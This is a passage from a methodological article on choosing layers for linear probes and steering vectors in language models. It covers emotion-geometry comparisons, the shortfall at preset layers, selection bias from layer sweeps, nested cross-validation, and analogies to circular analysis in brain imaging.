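| Gemma-3 1B | 26 | 9 (base), 15 (instruct) | 0.35, 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 15 in both versions | 0.54 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 24 | 13 (base), 11 (instruct) | 0.54, 0.46 |
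| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 11 in both versions | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 in both versions | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12, with the versions at most one layer apart | 0.38 |

The layers Jeong chose are all shallower than two-thirds depth. Jeong gives their range as 25% to 58% of model depth, although the lowest figure in the model-by-model discussion is 34.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong chose layer 12, while the two-thirds layer is 21.

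Jeong interprets the depth of the best layer as characteristic of a model's family, because the two Llama generations are close (39.3% for Llama 3.2 and 37.5% for Llama 3.1) despite their difference in size. The evidence for this is thin. Mistral, at 40.6%, is closer to Llama 3.2 than Llama 3.1 is, and all three differ by about a layer or less. The base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 are further apart than most of the families. Size does not explain the depths well either. Larger models tended to have earlier best layers, but the correlation of −0.48 was not significant (p = 0.11).

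### Similar geometry at different depths

Most of the 12 models share the similar emotion geometry that Jeong found in a Qwen and a Llama model, even though their best layers differ. With each model measured at its own best layer, correlations among the instruct versions of the five families other than Gemma-3 ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The highest was between the two Llama generations. The base and instruct versions within each of these families correlated at 0.918 or more, so instruction tuning changed the geometry little.

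These comparisons don't show that the depth matters, because they use only each model's best layer. Two models might agree as well or better at the same relative depth. The comparisons also don't show that the models compute emotions in the same way. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether evidence like Anthropic's requires a language model at all. It uses static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averages of these vectors were enough to decode emotions from stories, including on new topics and when the stories could not name the emotion. A story about a desperate man can describe arrest, unemployment and a broken marriage, and such words often occur near "desperate".

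The directions computed from stories outperformed those from the emotion words alone by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC, so the words do not account for all of the performance. But static vectors have no layers, so if much of the shared geometry comes from which words occur together in ordinary text, it could appear at many depths. Finding it at a particular layer would then be weak evidence of where a model processes emotion.

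The method can also change the geometry more than the choice of model does. Jeong built emotion vectors from text that the models generated, and at the same numerical precision their geometry correlated with that of the reading-based vectors at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two generation-based versions that differed in eight details of the procedure, including the layer, the token and the number of prompts, correlated at only 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences, but a researcher who copies only the layer from an emotion study could get quite different vectors even in the same model.

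### Gemma-3 and anisotropic models

The largest shift in Jeong's data, from layer 9 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B to layer 15 in the instruct version, may reflect a numerical problem rather than post-training. The base model's activations became unstable at 16-bit precision, and the mean cosine similarity was undefined from about layer 12, so the sweep could not have selected layer 15 even if it would have been the best layer at higher precision. Jeong recommends repeating the extraction in a more robust number format.

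The base model was also extremely anisotropic, meaning that its activations for different texts pointed in almost the same direction. Jeong found that the mean cosine similarity between activations for 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday," was 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 and 0.491 in the instruct version of Mistral 7B. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.997 differ by only $\sqrt{2(1-0.997)} \approx 0.08$ of their length. Numerical errors matter more when this small difference contains everything that distinguishes the texts.

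Base Gemma-3's emotion geometry correlated at only about 0.2 with that of every other model, including its own instruct version. Jeong argues that this is a measurement failure, not evidence that the model arranges emotions differently. Rescaling doesn't fix it, because subtracting a baseline from all of a model's distances and dividing by their spread leaves their order unchanged, and so also the rank correlation between two models. A correction would have to change the activation vectors before the cosines are computed, for example by removing the few directions that dominate them.

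Jeong instead recommends reporting each model's anisotropy next to its similarity scores and treating the scores as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. Instruct Gemma-3 is also above this threshold, at 0.982, although its correlations with the five other instruct models were higher, between 0.53 and 0.63. Its best layer, 15, is therefore also uncertain, so the apparent six-layer shift is weak evidence that post-training moves the layer where emotions are most distinct.

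## What goes wrong when the layer is fixed in advance?

When researchers reuse one layer across models, part of any difference in scores may arise because the layer suits one model better than another. The size of this error depends on how far each model's score at the shared layer falls below its best score.

### The error in a comparison

Let $S_M(\ell)$ be the score of model $M$ at layer $\ell$, such as a probe's AUROC, and let $P_M$ be its peak score. The shortfall at an anchor layer $a$ is

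$$g_M(a) = P_M - S_M(a),$$

which is never negative. If a study compares models $A$ and $B$ at layer $a$ (or at the corresponding layer in each, if their depths differ), the difference it measures is

$$S_A(a) - S_B(a) = (P_A - P_B) + g_B(a) - g_A(a).$$

Researchers usually want to know $P_A - P_B$, the difference between the two models' peak probe scores. If $a$ is the layer where $A$ peaks, then $g_A(a)$ is zero, but $B$ scores $g_B(a)$ below its own peak, so the comparison favours $A$ by $g_B(a)$. For example, if both models peak at 0.92 but $B$ scores only 0.81 at layer $a$, $A$ appears to represent the concept better by 0.11, although the whole difference comes from the choice of layer.

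The error can also reverse a ranking. If $B$ peaks at 0.95 but scores 0.86 at the inherited layer, $A$ appears to lead by 0.06 although $B$'s peak is 0.03 higher. The ranking reverses whenever $g_B(a) - g_A(a)$ exceeds $P_B - P_A$.

Collecting more test data doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong difference. Adding more target models doesn't help either, because each target's shortfall is zero or more while the source's is zero, so the average still favours the source. A layer set by a rule, such as 0.44 of the depth, doesn't systematically favour any one model. The error $g_B(a) - g_A(a)$ can then be positive or negative, and its size never exceeds the larger of the two shortfalls.

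The scores measured at layer $a$ are correct, since $B$ does score 0.81 there, but they are not a valid comparison of what the two models represent.

### Wide and narrow ranges of good layers

The shortfall is small if the anchor falls on a wide plateau in probe performance. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found such a plateau in the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to estimate how much it favoured each task. They then trained linear probes to predict these estimates from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. The correlation between predictions and estimates was about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose through the first half of the network, stayed near its maximum from layer 26 to layer 35 (0.825 at layer 32), and declined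 slowly after that. An anchor on this plateau would reduce the correlation only slightly, while one at layer 2 would reduce it by more than 0.2.

These figures come from training a new probe at each layer. Gilg and colleagues also took the probe from one layer and applied it, unchanged, to the activations of another. From layer 26 onward, a probe from any layer predicted well at any other. But probes from early layers did poorly on late activations, and vice versa, because their weights pointed in different directions. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and they were almost perpendicular to the probes from layers 2 to 17. Reusing a probe's weights at the wrong layer can therefore hurt predictions much more than training a new probe there. Loading activations from one layer too low would do little harm in the late layers.

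Even if probing works about equally well across a wide range of layers, steering may not. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. This strongly changed the model's choice only at layers 17 to 26, with the largest effect at layer 23. Layer 32, where the probe performed best, is outside that range.

A third measurement, made by copying the activation at the end of the user's message from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, gave yet another range of layers. Copying flipped the model's choice in more than half of the cases at layers 28 to 34, but almost never at layers up to 24 or from 35 onward. No single layer would have worked for both interventions. At layer 23, where steering worked best, copying had almost no effect.

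When the range of good layers is narrow, even a sweep can miss it. Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering test in Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe was at least as accurate as in Gemma. Reversing the direction of steering changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. They suggest this may be because Qwen's architecture sends each token through only some of its subnetworks.

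But this pilot covered ten pairs of tasks and six of Qwen's 48 layers (12, 24, 28, 33, 38 and 43). Gemma's range of layers 17 to 26 corresponds by relative depth to layers 13 to 20 in Qwen, which the pilot didn't include. It therefore doesn't rule out that steering works in Qwen at the depth where it worked in Gemma.

### Harder test data

The shortfall also depends on the test data. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on 15 vision models and nine language models. They recorded the residual stream after each layer and the vectors at seven other points inside the layer, such as the output of its attention heads. They then measured how much more accurate a probe was at the best layer and point than on the residual stream after the last layer. This gain is the shortfall with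 the last layer as the anchor.

For the vision models, gains were larger on harder datasets. Across 18 image datasets, the rank correlation between gain and difficulty, measured as the baseline probe's average error across models, was 0.87. In a 307-million-parameter version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, the gain was 0.1 percentage points on photographs of flowers and 8.4 points on rough sketches.

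This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the baseline was already 99.6% accurate on the flowers and no other location could have gained more than 0.4 points.

A more controlled experiment by Odonnat and colleagues avoids some of this problem. They trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or reduced contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. Limited room for improvement can explain why the gain grew, but not why the best layer changed. A layer chosen on clean data may therefore be too late for data unlike the training set.

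Only part of these gains comes from the choice of layer. When Odonnat and colleagues changed only the layer and stayed in the residual stream, they recovered on average 32% of the gain in the vision models and 39% in the language models. They also chose the best locations using the test data, which makes the gains somewhat too large.

The plateau can stay wide even on harder data. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one persona of Gemma and tested it on another, such as an evil character, the average correlation fell to about 0.44, but it was similar at all five layers they tested, from 25 to 53.

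The language models show how a shared location can affect a comparison between families. On 24 text-classification tasks, a probe at the last layer was 58.9% accurate in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 57.6% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a lead of 1.3 points for Llama. At each model's best location, the figures were 61.3% and 61.6%. Qwen's shortfall was 4.0 points and Llama's was 2.4, so the measured lead was

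$$(61.3 - 61.6) + 4.0 - 2.4 = 1.3.$$

Qwen's lead of 0.3 points at the best locations is too small to mean much, but Llama's lead has disappeared. Changing only the depth would not have shown this, because Llama still led by 1.4 points with both probes on the residual stream at 60% depth. The two models tied at 61.1% when Odonnat and colleagues instead probed the normalised vector that enters the layer's feed-forward part, at the same depth.

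One recommendation is to always place the probe 60% of the way through a language model. This came within 0.7 points of the best location in all nine models, even though the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. However, 60% is the average of the best depths in these same models, so the rule hasn't yet been shown to work on models that weren't used to choose it.

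### What a preset layer protects against

If researchers fix the layer before seeing any results, they can't tune it to those results, so the score at that layer is an ordinary test score with an ordinary confidence interval. A preset layer also treats every model family the same way. This reasoning doesn't apply to a layer that researchers found by a sweep on the source model, because they tuned that layer to only one of the models in the comparison.

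Because $S_M(a)$ can't be higher than $P_M$, a high score at the preset layer shows that the concept is readable in the model at least that well. A low score shows only that the probe did poorly at that layer. A preset layer can therefore be enough to show that several families represent a concept, but not that one family lacks it or represents it less well. Showing either of those requires knowing the shortfall in each model, which takes a sweep over layers.

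### A preset layer with a sweep to check it

Sadeghi and Becker combined the two approaches. They asked whether the direction that detects a concept best is also the one that steers a model best. To find out, they built a series of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of class means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction avoids coordinates that vary a lot within a class, as a good probe does. When $\lambda$ is large, it approaches $\Delta\mu$. They measured each direction's AUROC and its steering effect, and compared steering effects at the same side effect, meaning the same average change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to $\Delta\mu$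 than the best probe was, in all three models.

They ran these tests on their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at the preset depth, about 0.44 of the way through the network, then repeated them at ten depths from one-eighth to seven-eighths. At depths of three-eighths or more, the AUROC for each concept in each model varied by at most 0.04.

The preset layer had the highest AUROC of the ten layers in Llama, averaged over truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could correctly answer a trivia question. Its average was 0.957 in Qwen, where the best layer reached 0.960, and 0.960 in Gemma, where the best layer reached 0.962. On any single concept, it fell short of the best layer by at most 0.006. A much earlier preset layer would have done worse. On the trivia questions in Gemma, the AUROC was 0.650 at one-eighth of the depth and 0.937 at the best layer.

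The main finding held across layers. The best steering directions were closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probes were in 59 of the 60 combinations of three models, two concepts and ten depths. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding $\Delta\mu$ barely steered the model.

In the sweep, the size of the steering effect varied far more across layers than the AUROC did. The table gives the effect of adding $\Delta\mu$, measured as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive words over negative ones.

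| Steering effect | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, preset layer | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.561 |
| Truthfulness, best of ten layers | 0.455 (layer 10) | 0.600 (layer 14) | 0.561 (layer 21) |
| Sentiment, preset layer | 0.849 | 0.589 | 0.732 |
| Sentiment, best of ten layers | 1.135 (layer 28) | 1.359 (layer 28) | 0.967 (layer 24) |

For truthfulness, the preset layer was also the best of the ten in Qwen, so comparing Llama with Qwen there amounts to using a layer chosen on Qwen. Qwen scored 0.267 higher than Llama at that layer. Of this gap, 0.145 was the difference between the two models' best scores, and 0.122 was the difference between Llama's best score and its score at the preset layer.

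For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker note that steering moved Llama the most at the preset layer, but moved Qwen the most when each model was steered at its best layer. Comparisons between layers are only rough, because they set the permitted side effect separately at each layer. In the truthfulness runs on Llama, the permitted side effect was about 15 times larger at layer 28 than at layer 4, so late layers may appear more effective partly because they were steered more strongly.

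One of their secondary results also depended on the layer. They tested whether some direction between the probe and $\Delta\mu$ steers at least 10% better than $\Delta\mu$ itself. For truthfulness, they found no such direction at the preset layer in any of the three models, but they did find one at layers 16 and 18 of Llama, at layer 15 of Gemma, and at six of the ten layers in Qwen. If they had tested only the preset layers, the three negative results would have looked like agreement between families.

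Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models to say "I don't know" more often, but only at the preset layer, and they say they don't know how those results change with depth.

### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes at one layer

The same error can affect a comparison of two methods on one model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that use the features of a sparse autoencoder. The ordinary probes were logistic regression and four other methods, all using the model's raw activations. The sparse autoencoder probes were classifiers trained on only the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes.

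Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each of 113 classification datasets, picks the one with the best validation AUROC, and then measures its test AUROC. They ran this procedure with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, adding autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding them also gave no consistent benefit when training data was scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other.

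These experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because the ordinary probes did best there on average. This choice keeps the ordinary probes' average shortfall small, but may not do so for the autoencoder probes.

A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that comparing probes at one fixed layer is probably unfair to sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes. The model may represent a concept in a few features at another layer but not at layer 20. An SAE probe limited to a few features would then do badly at layer 20, while an ordinary probe could still do reasonably well by combining many features that are only weakly related to the concept. The commenter proposed a fairer test that lets the researcher choose from several layers for each method.

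The respondent in the thread agreed that using one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but added, "I'd be surprised if it made a big difference". Kantamneni and colleagues did not run the proposed test, so the size of the effect is unknown. When they repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder probes gave no improvement there either. But this result may have the same bias, because the experiments used layer 16, which was again the ordinary probes' best layer.

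Other choices in the study favoured the autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores to choose the autoencoders and the number of features, which they describe as a slight leak of test data. When several methods tied on validation data, they picked an autoencoder probe.

They also showed how much it can matter to fix a setting for only one side of a comparison, though the setting was the token rather than the layer. When the autoencoder probes could combine features from every token, they beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. That share dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

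Searching over layers as well would take more validation data, which a researcher with few examples doesn't have. With very small training sets, most methods in this study already had perfect validation AUROC, so it couldn't distinguish between them, and adding layers would produce more ties. The researcher could instead choose a layer for each method on other, larger datasets and then keep it fixed. The layer would still be preset, but neither method would have to use the layer that suits the other.

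## What goes wrong when the layer is chosen by its score?

Sweeping every layer and reporting each model's best one avoids the shortfall of an anchor layer. But the best score in a sweep is usually too high, because the winning layer's lead is partly due to luck.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a truth probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at every one of a model's 32 layers. With about 250 true and 250 false statements in the test set, the measured scores scatter around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the errors at different layers are independent and roughly normal, the highest of $n$ scores exceeds the true value by $0.02 \times m_n$ on average, where

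$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function, so $\Phi(x)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ errors stay below $x$ standard deviations. For 32 layers, $m_n$ is 2.07 and the expected best score is 0.841, even though all the layers are equally good.

On new test data, the winning layer would score 0.80 on average. Reporting its first score is circular, since the layer won only because its sampling error on those data was high. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. The interval around the best score lies entirely above the true value whenever at least one of the 32 sampling errors exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which happens in $1 - 0.975^{32}$, or 56%, of such sweeps. For a layer fixed in advance, it happens 2.5% of the time.

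In a real sweep, the errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the excess smaller. In the simple case where every pair of layers has errors with correlation $\rho$, the excess shrinks to $0.02\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n$, because the shared part of the error shifts every layer's score equally and can't affect which one scores highest. For 32 layers, a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ reduces the excess from 0.041 to 0.013.

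Deeper models have more layers that could score well by chance. With independent errors, the expected excess for an 80-layer model is 0.049, so probing every layer gives it an undeserved lead of about 0.007 over a 32-layer model. Correlation between layers shrinks this lead too, and probing the same number of layers in each model removes most of it. The bias is larger when a swept model is compared with one probed at a preset layer, because the swept model gains the whole 0.041.

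The shape of the depth profile can affect the excess more than the number of layers does. If one layer is clearly better than the rest, it is chosen regardless of noise, and its score has almost no excess. On a plateau of 30 equally good layers, the excess can reach 0.041. Comparing peak scores therefore tends to favour the model with the broader plateau.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define it as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result isn't independent of the selection. They demonstrated it on brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. The researchers used all the scans to select the voxels that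 responded differently to any two conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half.

A classifier trained on half of the brain scans could tell from the other half which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgement they were making, with more than 90% accuracy. The same steps gave equally high accuracy on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but the kind of object could still be decoded with about 75% accuracy.

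Kriegeskorte and colleagues then read the 134 brain-imaging papers of this type that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since many of the distortions may have been small. Choosing one layer out of a few dozen also inflates the score by chance much less than choosing a set of voxels out of thousands. If 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.50, and their measured AUROCs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best layer will score about 0.54 on average.

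In brain imaging, selecting a region by anatomy alone is considered safe because anatomy can't depend on the noise in the scans. Choosing a probe layer at a preset relative depth has the same advantage.

### Six models of brain signals

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of using test data to choose a probe layer. They tested six models that process EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Five were public, and the researchers built the sixth. Like language models, these networks have successive layers, and a researcher can fit a probe at each. In one benchmark, APAVA, the probe distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. In the other two, BCI IV 2a and Lee2019, it identifies which movement a person is imagining. The researchers also tested an untrained version of each model,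 with the same architecture but random weights, making 36 cases across the three benchmarks.

For each case, let $V_s$ be the probe's score at stage $s$ on the selection split, and $R_s$ its score on the test split. Jeon and colleagues chose the stage with the highest selection score, $\hat{s} = \arg\max_s V_s$. The peak-minus-output gap is the test score at that stage minus the test score at the model's output stage:

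$$G = R_{\hat{s}} - R_{\text{out}}.$$

The selection penalty is the amount by which the best test score at any stage exceeds the test score at the chosen one:

$$\pi = \max_s R_s - R_{\hat{s}}.$$

The gap is positive if an intermediate stage is better than the output. A researcher who chose the stage on test data would report $G + \pi$, which equals the best test score minus the output's test score and can't be negative because the output is one of the candidates. Even if the output stage is truly the best, noise will usually make some intermediate stage appear to beat it.

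The selection penalty averaged 0.034 over the 36 cases and reached 0.191 for the model EEGPT on APAVA. In nine cases, the gap was positive when Jeon and colleagues chose the stage on test data but below −0.01 when they chose it on the selection split. For LuMamba on APAVA, the gap fell from +0.006 to −0.139. In these nine cases, an intermediate stage would have seemed to beat the output only because of how the stage was chosen.

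A clear gap remained in 11 cases. The largest, +0.202, was for the researchers' own model on Lee2019, where an early stage reached an AUROC of about 0.71 and the output was close to chance at 0.507. The untrained twin had almost the same depth profile, with a gap of +0.183, so the peak was real but came from the architecture of the model's first stages and had almost nothing to do with training. Without this control, the network would seem to have learned something useful and then lost it in its later layers.

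The same control applies to any layer sweep. If a copy with random weights peaks at the same layer with nearly the same score, training can't have caused the peak. One copy isn't enough, because two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115 in one case. Jeon and colleagues also call their study exploratory, partly because they had used Lee2019 while developing their model.

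### A search that cost little

The penalty was much smaller in a study of spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models from seven families for properties of words, such as their last letter, using 11 tasks with about 800 examples each. They divided the examples into three folds that shared no words and chose the layer for each test fold by its accuracy on the other two. Choosing the best layer on all the data instead raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

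At an accuracy of 0.7, 800 examples give a sampling error of about 0.016. If the errors at twelve layers were independent, the excess would be about 0.026. The measured values are lower, as expected if errors at different layers are correlated and some layers really are better than others.

The study's main result could easily have been an artefact of layer selection. The answer position (the last token of the prompt) holds more information about a property of the word when the prompt asks for that property. In some tasks this increase grows with model size, and larger models tend to have more layers to choose from. Preliminary runs probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances of a high score, so the researchers switched to 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

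The researchers had also decided beforehand to restate their preliminary results if the penalty averaged more than 0.03 and its correlation with model depth exceeded 0.5. The penalties stayed below 0.02, and their correlations with depth ranged from −0.57 to +0.48 across tasks, most of them negative. The growth with model size remained significant in the four tasks where the answer position holds little of this information unless the prompt asks for it. It was not significant in two counting tasks, which the researchers had rebuilt so that the answer couldn't be inferred from word length.

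### When is the penalty large?

Write each test score as a true score plus an error, $R_s = T_s + e_s$, and let $s^*$ be the layer with the highest test score. Then

$$\pi = (T_{s^*} - T_{\hat{s}}) + e_{s^*} - e_{\hat{s}}.$$

The researcher chose $\hat{s}$ on separate data, so $e_{\hat{s}}$ is zero on average. The average penalty is therefore the luck in the highest test score, $e_{s^*}$, plus the true difference between the two layers. More test data reduces the luck. The true difference depends on how good a layer the researcher can pick using the selection split.

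A plateau reduces the harm from choosing the wrong layer, but it doesn't stop the highest test score from being inflated. If all 32 layers are equally good, the choice of layer doesn't matter, but the selection penalty still averages 0.041 in the example above because of that inflation.

| Benchmark | Test data | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Jeon and colleagues) | 159 five-second windows from four people | 0.075 (AUROC) |
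| BCI IV 2a (Jeon and colleagues) | 1,152 windows from two people | 0.016 (accuracy) |
| Lee2019 (Jeon and colleagues) | 2,600 windows | 0.011 (AUROC) |
| Spelling tasks (Acharya and colleagues) | about 800 examples per task | 0.001–0.019 (accuracy) |

Sample size explains much of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 159 to 2,600 windows should divide the penalty by about four, but it actually divides it by about seven. Windows from the same person resemble one another, so 159 windows from four people contain less information than 159 independent ones. A stage that works well for the people in the selection split may also work poorly for those four.

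Language data can have the same hidden grouping. Sadeghi and Becker point out that their TruthfulQA answers come in groups of about seven per question, so confidence intervals that treat the answers as independent are too narrow. Selection otherwise matters little in their data, which have up to 4,000 questions per concept and a broad plateau. They first picked the best direction at each layer on the same data they used for the reported scores. When they instead picked it on one half of the data and scored it on the other, the best layer changed only for sentiment in Llama, where the new best layer led by 0.002.

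The true difference between layers matters when the test data differ in kind from the selection data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, a common and careful rule. The rule can't bias the scores on other datasets, but it can pick a layer whose probe works only on data like the training set.

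In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) re-created eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They usually chose each probe's layer on data held out from its training set, but for two probes this rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, and the other on the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about deception. Very early layers can probably separate such examples by their wording. For these two probes, they instead chose the layers on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play, which gave layers 22 and 36.

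It is harder to measure how much this kind of mismatch lowers a probe's performance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained truth probes on medical statements in textbook style and tested them on the same kind of statement rewritten as a patient's question, a clinical note or casual chat. When they used the test scores to choose the best layer for each style, AUROC fell by 0.095 on average from the textbook style to the others. When they chose one layer per model using only textbook statements, it fell by 0.160. For Gemma-2-2B, the drop was 0.064 with the first method and 0.177 with the second.

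Part of the difference between 0.095 and 0.160 is a real loss, and part is luck in the scores of the layers chosen on test data. Each style had only 200 test statements, which gives a sampling error of about 0.037 at an AUROC of 0.7. Independent errors of that size over 16 layers would add about 0.065, which is the whole difference. But the errors are correlated, so luck probably explains less than that. Mishra and colleagues also report that a median of eight layers, about half of those they probed, had confidence intervals overlapping the best layer's. This suggests that many layers perform about equally well, but with so few statements, the intervals would overlap even for layers that differ noticeably.

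### Nested selection

With plenty of data, researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on a selection split and scoring it once on a test split. With few examples, they often use cross-validation instead, training on most of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the held-out part. If they choose the layer by its cross-validated score, the winning layer's score has the same upward bias.

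Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how large the bias can be on data without any signal. They simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They then tuned each classifier's settings to minimise its cross-validated error. The best setting had a cross-validated error below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for another.

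Their solution, nested cross-validation, repeats the choice of settings inside every fold. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the same procedure to earlier work by the statistician Stone. For a probe's layer, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into, say, five outer folds. Keep related examples together, such as all answers to one question or all recordings of one person.
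2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other four into inner folds.
3. At every layer, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth. Rotate through all four and average the scores.
4. Choose the layer with the highest average.
5. Train a new probe at that layer on all four inner folds, and score it once on the fold set aside in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each outer fold and average the five scores.

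For a 32-layer model, this requires training 5 × 4 × 32 = 640 small classifiers and five final ones. The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, which may differ between outer folds. To get one probe for later use, the researcher runs steps 3 to 5 once more on all the data, without the final scoring.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their layer selection is not fully nested. With their folds labeled A, B and C, they chose the layer for testing on A by the accuracies on B and C, but the probe they scored on B had trained on A and C. Fold A therefore had some influence on the choice, which may have made the held-out accuracy slightly too high and the measured penalty slightly too small. In a fully nested selection, the probe scored on C would be trained only on B, and the probe scored on B only on C.

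Rotating over random seeds works similarly. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chose injection layers, strengths and readout layers on two seeds and scored them on a third. This protects against luck only if each seed draws different data. In three of Jeon and colleagues' benchmarks, the split was fixed, so a new seed did not change a trained model's probe score.

The search usually covers more than layers. Trying four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 128 candidates, and the expected excess with independent errors of 0.02 rises to 0.052. Every setting chosen by its score belongs inside the inner loop. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) found that the effects of over-fitting during such tuning can be as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms.

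They also showed that a longer search can produce a worse classifier. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 points each, they tuned a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. This error kept falling, but after about 30 to 40 steps the average true error began to rise because further tuning fitted noise in the sample. With very little data, choosing from a short list of layers may therefore work better than searching every layer.

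Nested selection doesn't make the choice of layer stable when the selection split is small. On APAVA, where the selection split had 157 windows, one model outscored an untrained version of itself by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another. Several stages nearly tied on that split, and the two runs picked different ones.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels and repeat the entire sweep many times, much as Gröger and colleagues and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) do for the maximum over pairs of layers. This tests whether the best score is higher than a sweep would find by chance. It doesn't show how much a score of 0.85 overstates the true one. Estimating that requires data that weren't used to choose the layer.

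## How can one tell whether a probe reads the concept or only a property of its layer?

Nested selection gives a fair estimate of a probe's score but doesn't show which feature of the activations produces that score. A probe can use any feature that differs between the two groups of examples, and different features are easy to read at different depths. The choice of layer therefore also determines which shortcuts the probe can take.

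### What is easy to read at each depth

A token's embedding depends only on the token itself, so a probe can most easily identify the word in the first layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover each token's identity from the residual stream. Their accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, then fell, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. According to the paper, this is a reason not to treat depth as a smooth progression from words to meanings.

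A model's next output becomes readable in its late layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the logit lens to five types of prompt with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the lens never ranked the correct answer first in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with the rise in the last quarter of the network.

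An early layer thus suits a probe that relies on individual words, and a late layer suits one that relies on what the model will output next. A study that picks each family's best layer may therefore compare a word shortcut in one family with an output shortcut in another.

### When single words carry the label

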